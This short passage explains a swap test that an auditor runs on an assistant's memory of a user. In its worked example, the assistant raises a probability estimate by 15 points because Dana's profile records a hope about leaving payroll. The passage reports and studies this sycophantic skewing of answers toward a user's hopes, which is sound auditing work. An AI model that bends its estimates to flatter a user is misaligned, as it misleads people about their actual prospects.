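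For a single user, the auditor can run a swap test on the assistant's memory. Suppose Dana's profile includes the line "hopes to leave payroll by spring". The auditor deletes it, asks Dana's question again several times, and compares the answers with those given after harmless rewordings of the profile. If the implied probability falls from 70% to 55% only when the line is missing, the assistant had raised its estimate by 15 points because of Dana's hope. The auditor still doesn't know whether 55% is right for Dana.
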